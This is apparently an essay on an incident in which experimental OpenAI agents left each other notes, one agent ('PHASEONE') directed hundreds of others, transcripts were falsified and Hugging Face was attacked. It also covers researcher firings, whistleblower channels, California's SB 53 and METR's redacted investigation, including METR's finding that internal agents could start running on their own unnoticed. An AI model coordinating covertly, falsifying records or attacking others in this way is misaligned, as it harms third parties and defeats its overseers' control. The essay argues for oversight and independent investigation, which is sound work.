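In each case, someone who had raised concerns lost their job, and OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to their views on safety. That pattern is worrying, but one would expect to see it in the news whether or not OpenAI was punishing people for their views, because reporters rarely write about an engineer outside safety who is fired for forwarding a document. The most useful missing figure is how many people outside safety OpenAI has dismissed for similar breaches. If it usually gives them a warning instead, the researchers' case is much stronger.

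The firings will probably make other employees more cautious, whoever is right. A researcher who thinks she may show outside evaluators nine documents out of ten, but does not know which one would get her fired, will probably stop showing them anything without written permission. For this reason, the three asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups.

They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That had not happened by November, when OpenAI chose METR as one of its embedded assessors. The terms cover conversations with employees, which meets part of the researchers' request.

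### Where an employee can take a concern

An engineer who sees agents leaving each other notes needs a quick way to reach someone who can stop the run, and the failures of May and June involved this kind of alarm. An employee who thinks her managers are ignoring a serious danger instead needs a way to report it without going through them, and protection if they find out. Nobody has alleged that managers punished or tried to silence the team that noticed the message board.

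Companies have built their formal channels mostly for complaints about managers. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after a year in which its leaving agreements had damaged its reputation. The agreements had required former staff to keep silent about the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Altman said that OpenAI removed these clauses in May 2024. The policy offers a hotline that accepts anonymous reports, and it also lets employees report breaches of the Preparedness Framework.

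Anthropic linked its reporting channel more closely to its safety framework. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint was about the officer's own conduct. This route is clearer than a general hotline because the officer can refuse to approve a release. Anthropic also promised not to use agreements that would stop people from publicly raising safety concerns.

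Google DeepMind employees are covered by Google's code of conduct, which directs concerns to managers, human resources, Google's compliance staff or a helpline that takes anonymous reports. This system is well established and also handles bribery, harassment and expenses, but the person who answers may not understand why a test result is alarming. Many of Google DeepMind's researchers work in London, where the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report dangers to health or safety. The act allows them to go to the press only under strict conditions.

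California's SB 53 has set minimum requirements for handling employees' reports since January 2026. Large frontier developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, update each person who uses it monthly on what has happened with their report, and tell directors about the reports every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove, to a higher standard than she had to meet, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

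The law protects only reports of a breach of the law or of a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. In May an agent was asking other agents for a missing file, and hardly anyone would have called that a risk of 50 deaths. The early signs of an accident usually look trivial, so a company needs an internal rule that rewards people for reporting them.

SB 53 also protects employees' reports only if they go to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to investigate. METR is none of these, so if Korbak's account is correct, the law's main protection would probably not cover his conversations with it, even though OpenAI had told him to help it. He might still be protected for concerns he had raised with his managers. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter,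 *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise. SB 53 provides for the first two but not the independent organisation.

### Secrecy and outside checking

OpenAI has a good reason to restrict what its staff share. During the July investigation, its researchers handled stolen passwords and descriptions of flaws that nobody had fixed yet. A criminal who obtained one of those descriptions could have used it in another attack. The weights of the experimental model also needed protection, since anyone who stole them would have had a model that could hack very persistently.

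Outside evaluators need much the same material. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, and their understanding improved with each one. At first they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage in a project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. By then OpenAI had given them a fuller set of transcripts, because they had complained that the earlier set was incomplete. An evaluator given only a summary would not have known what to complain about.

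METR had already shown the value of such access by identifying a similar risk before the July incident. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* for March to June 2026 says it concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without people knowing.

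"Sensitive" information can include an unrepaired flaw that is dangerous to reveal, a training method that may be worth a lot of money to a competitor, or a record of who ignored a warning, which is mainly embarrassing. OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and removed some figures, citing intellectual property. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, because nobody else outside OpenAI has seen what was removed.

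METR disclosed the pressure it was under. It took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It also said it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, argued that a study OpenAI could redact "cannot be called an independent report in any sense".

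That goes too far, since METR published unflattering findings, including the falsified transcripts. But the commenter is right that OpenAI holds the power. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine and the questions METR could answer, and it can decline to invite METR again. Those choices are probably why the report explains the agents' actions so well but leaves out what the managers did.

Public pressure filled some of the gap. Three days after OpenAI's first disclosure, executives elsewhere in the industry were calling for more information (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Hugging Face then published a 23-page account, while OpenAI offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after the disclosure. That is quick for a complicated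 investigation, and the company gave a public talk about the incident in the meantime. Still, people could compare the two companies' accounts only because Hugging Face was a technology company able to investigate and willing to publish. If the victim had been a small firm, OpenAI's account might have been the only one.

Aviation has dealt with a similar conflict for decades. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records from the manufacturer and the airline. Their engineers join the investigation because they know the aircraft best, but the board decides what to publish. It releases relevant parts of the cockpit conversation as a transcript, but the law forbids it to release the recording. This gives investigators full access and the public the information it needs, without letting the company under investigation decide what to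 disclose. METR has proposed a step in this direction, in which AI companies would keep systematic records of such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face's chief executive has called for a law requiring companies to disclose attacks by their agents, The Next Web reported.

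Without such a law, bringing assessors inside the company is a sensible compromise. An assessor who works in OpenAI's offices can read documents on OpenAI's computers, so no copy has to leave the building. The contract also settles in advance what she may see, which protects the employees who answer her questions from having to guess what they can share. If this arrangement had existed in July, Korbak would have had fewer decisions to make about what he could send to METR.

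It does not cover everything that safety staff do with outsiders. Balesni was trying to persuade rival companies to agree on limits, not helping an assessor, and such talks require each side to reveal something about its plans. A workable rule might let staff discuss the kind of limit they want but not the design of an unreleased model, and name a manager who must decide unclear cases within a day. OpenAI would then have a clear basis for dismissing anyone who broke the rule, and other staff would know that they had not broken it.
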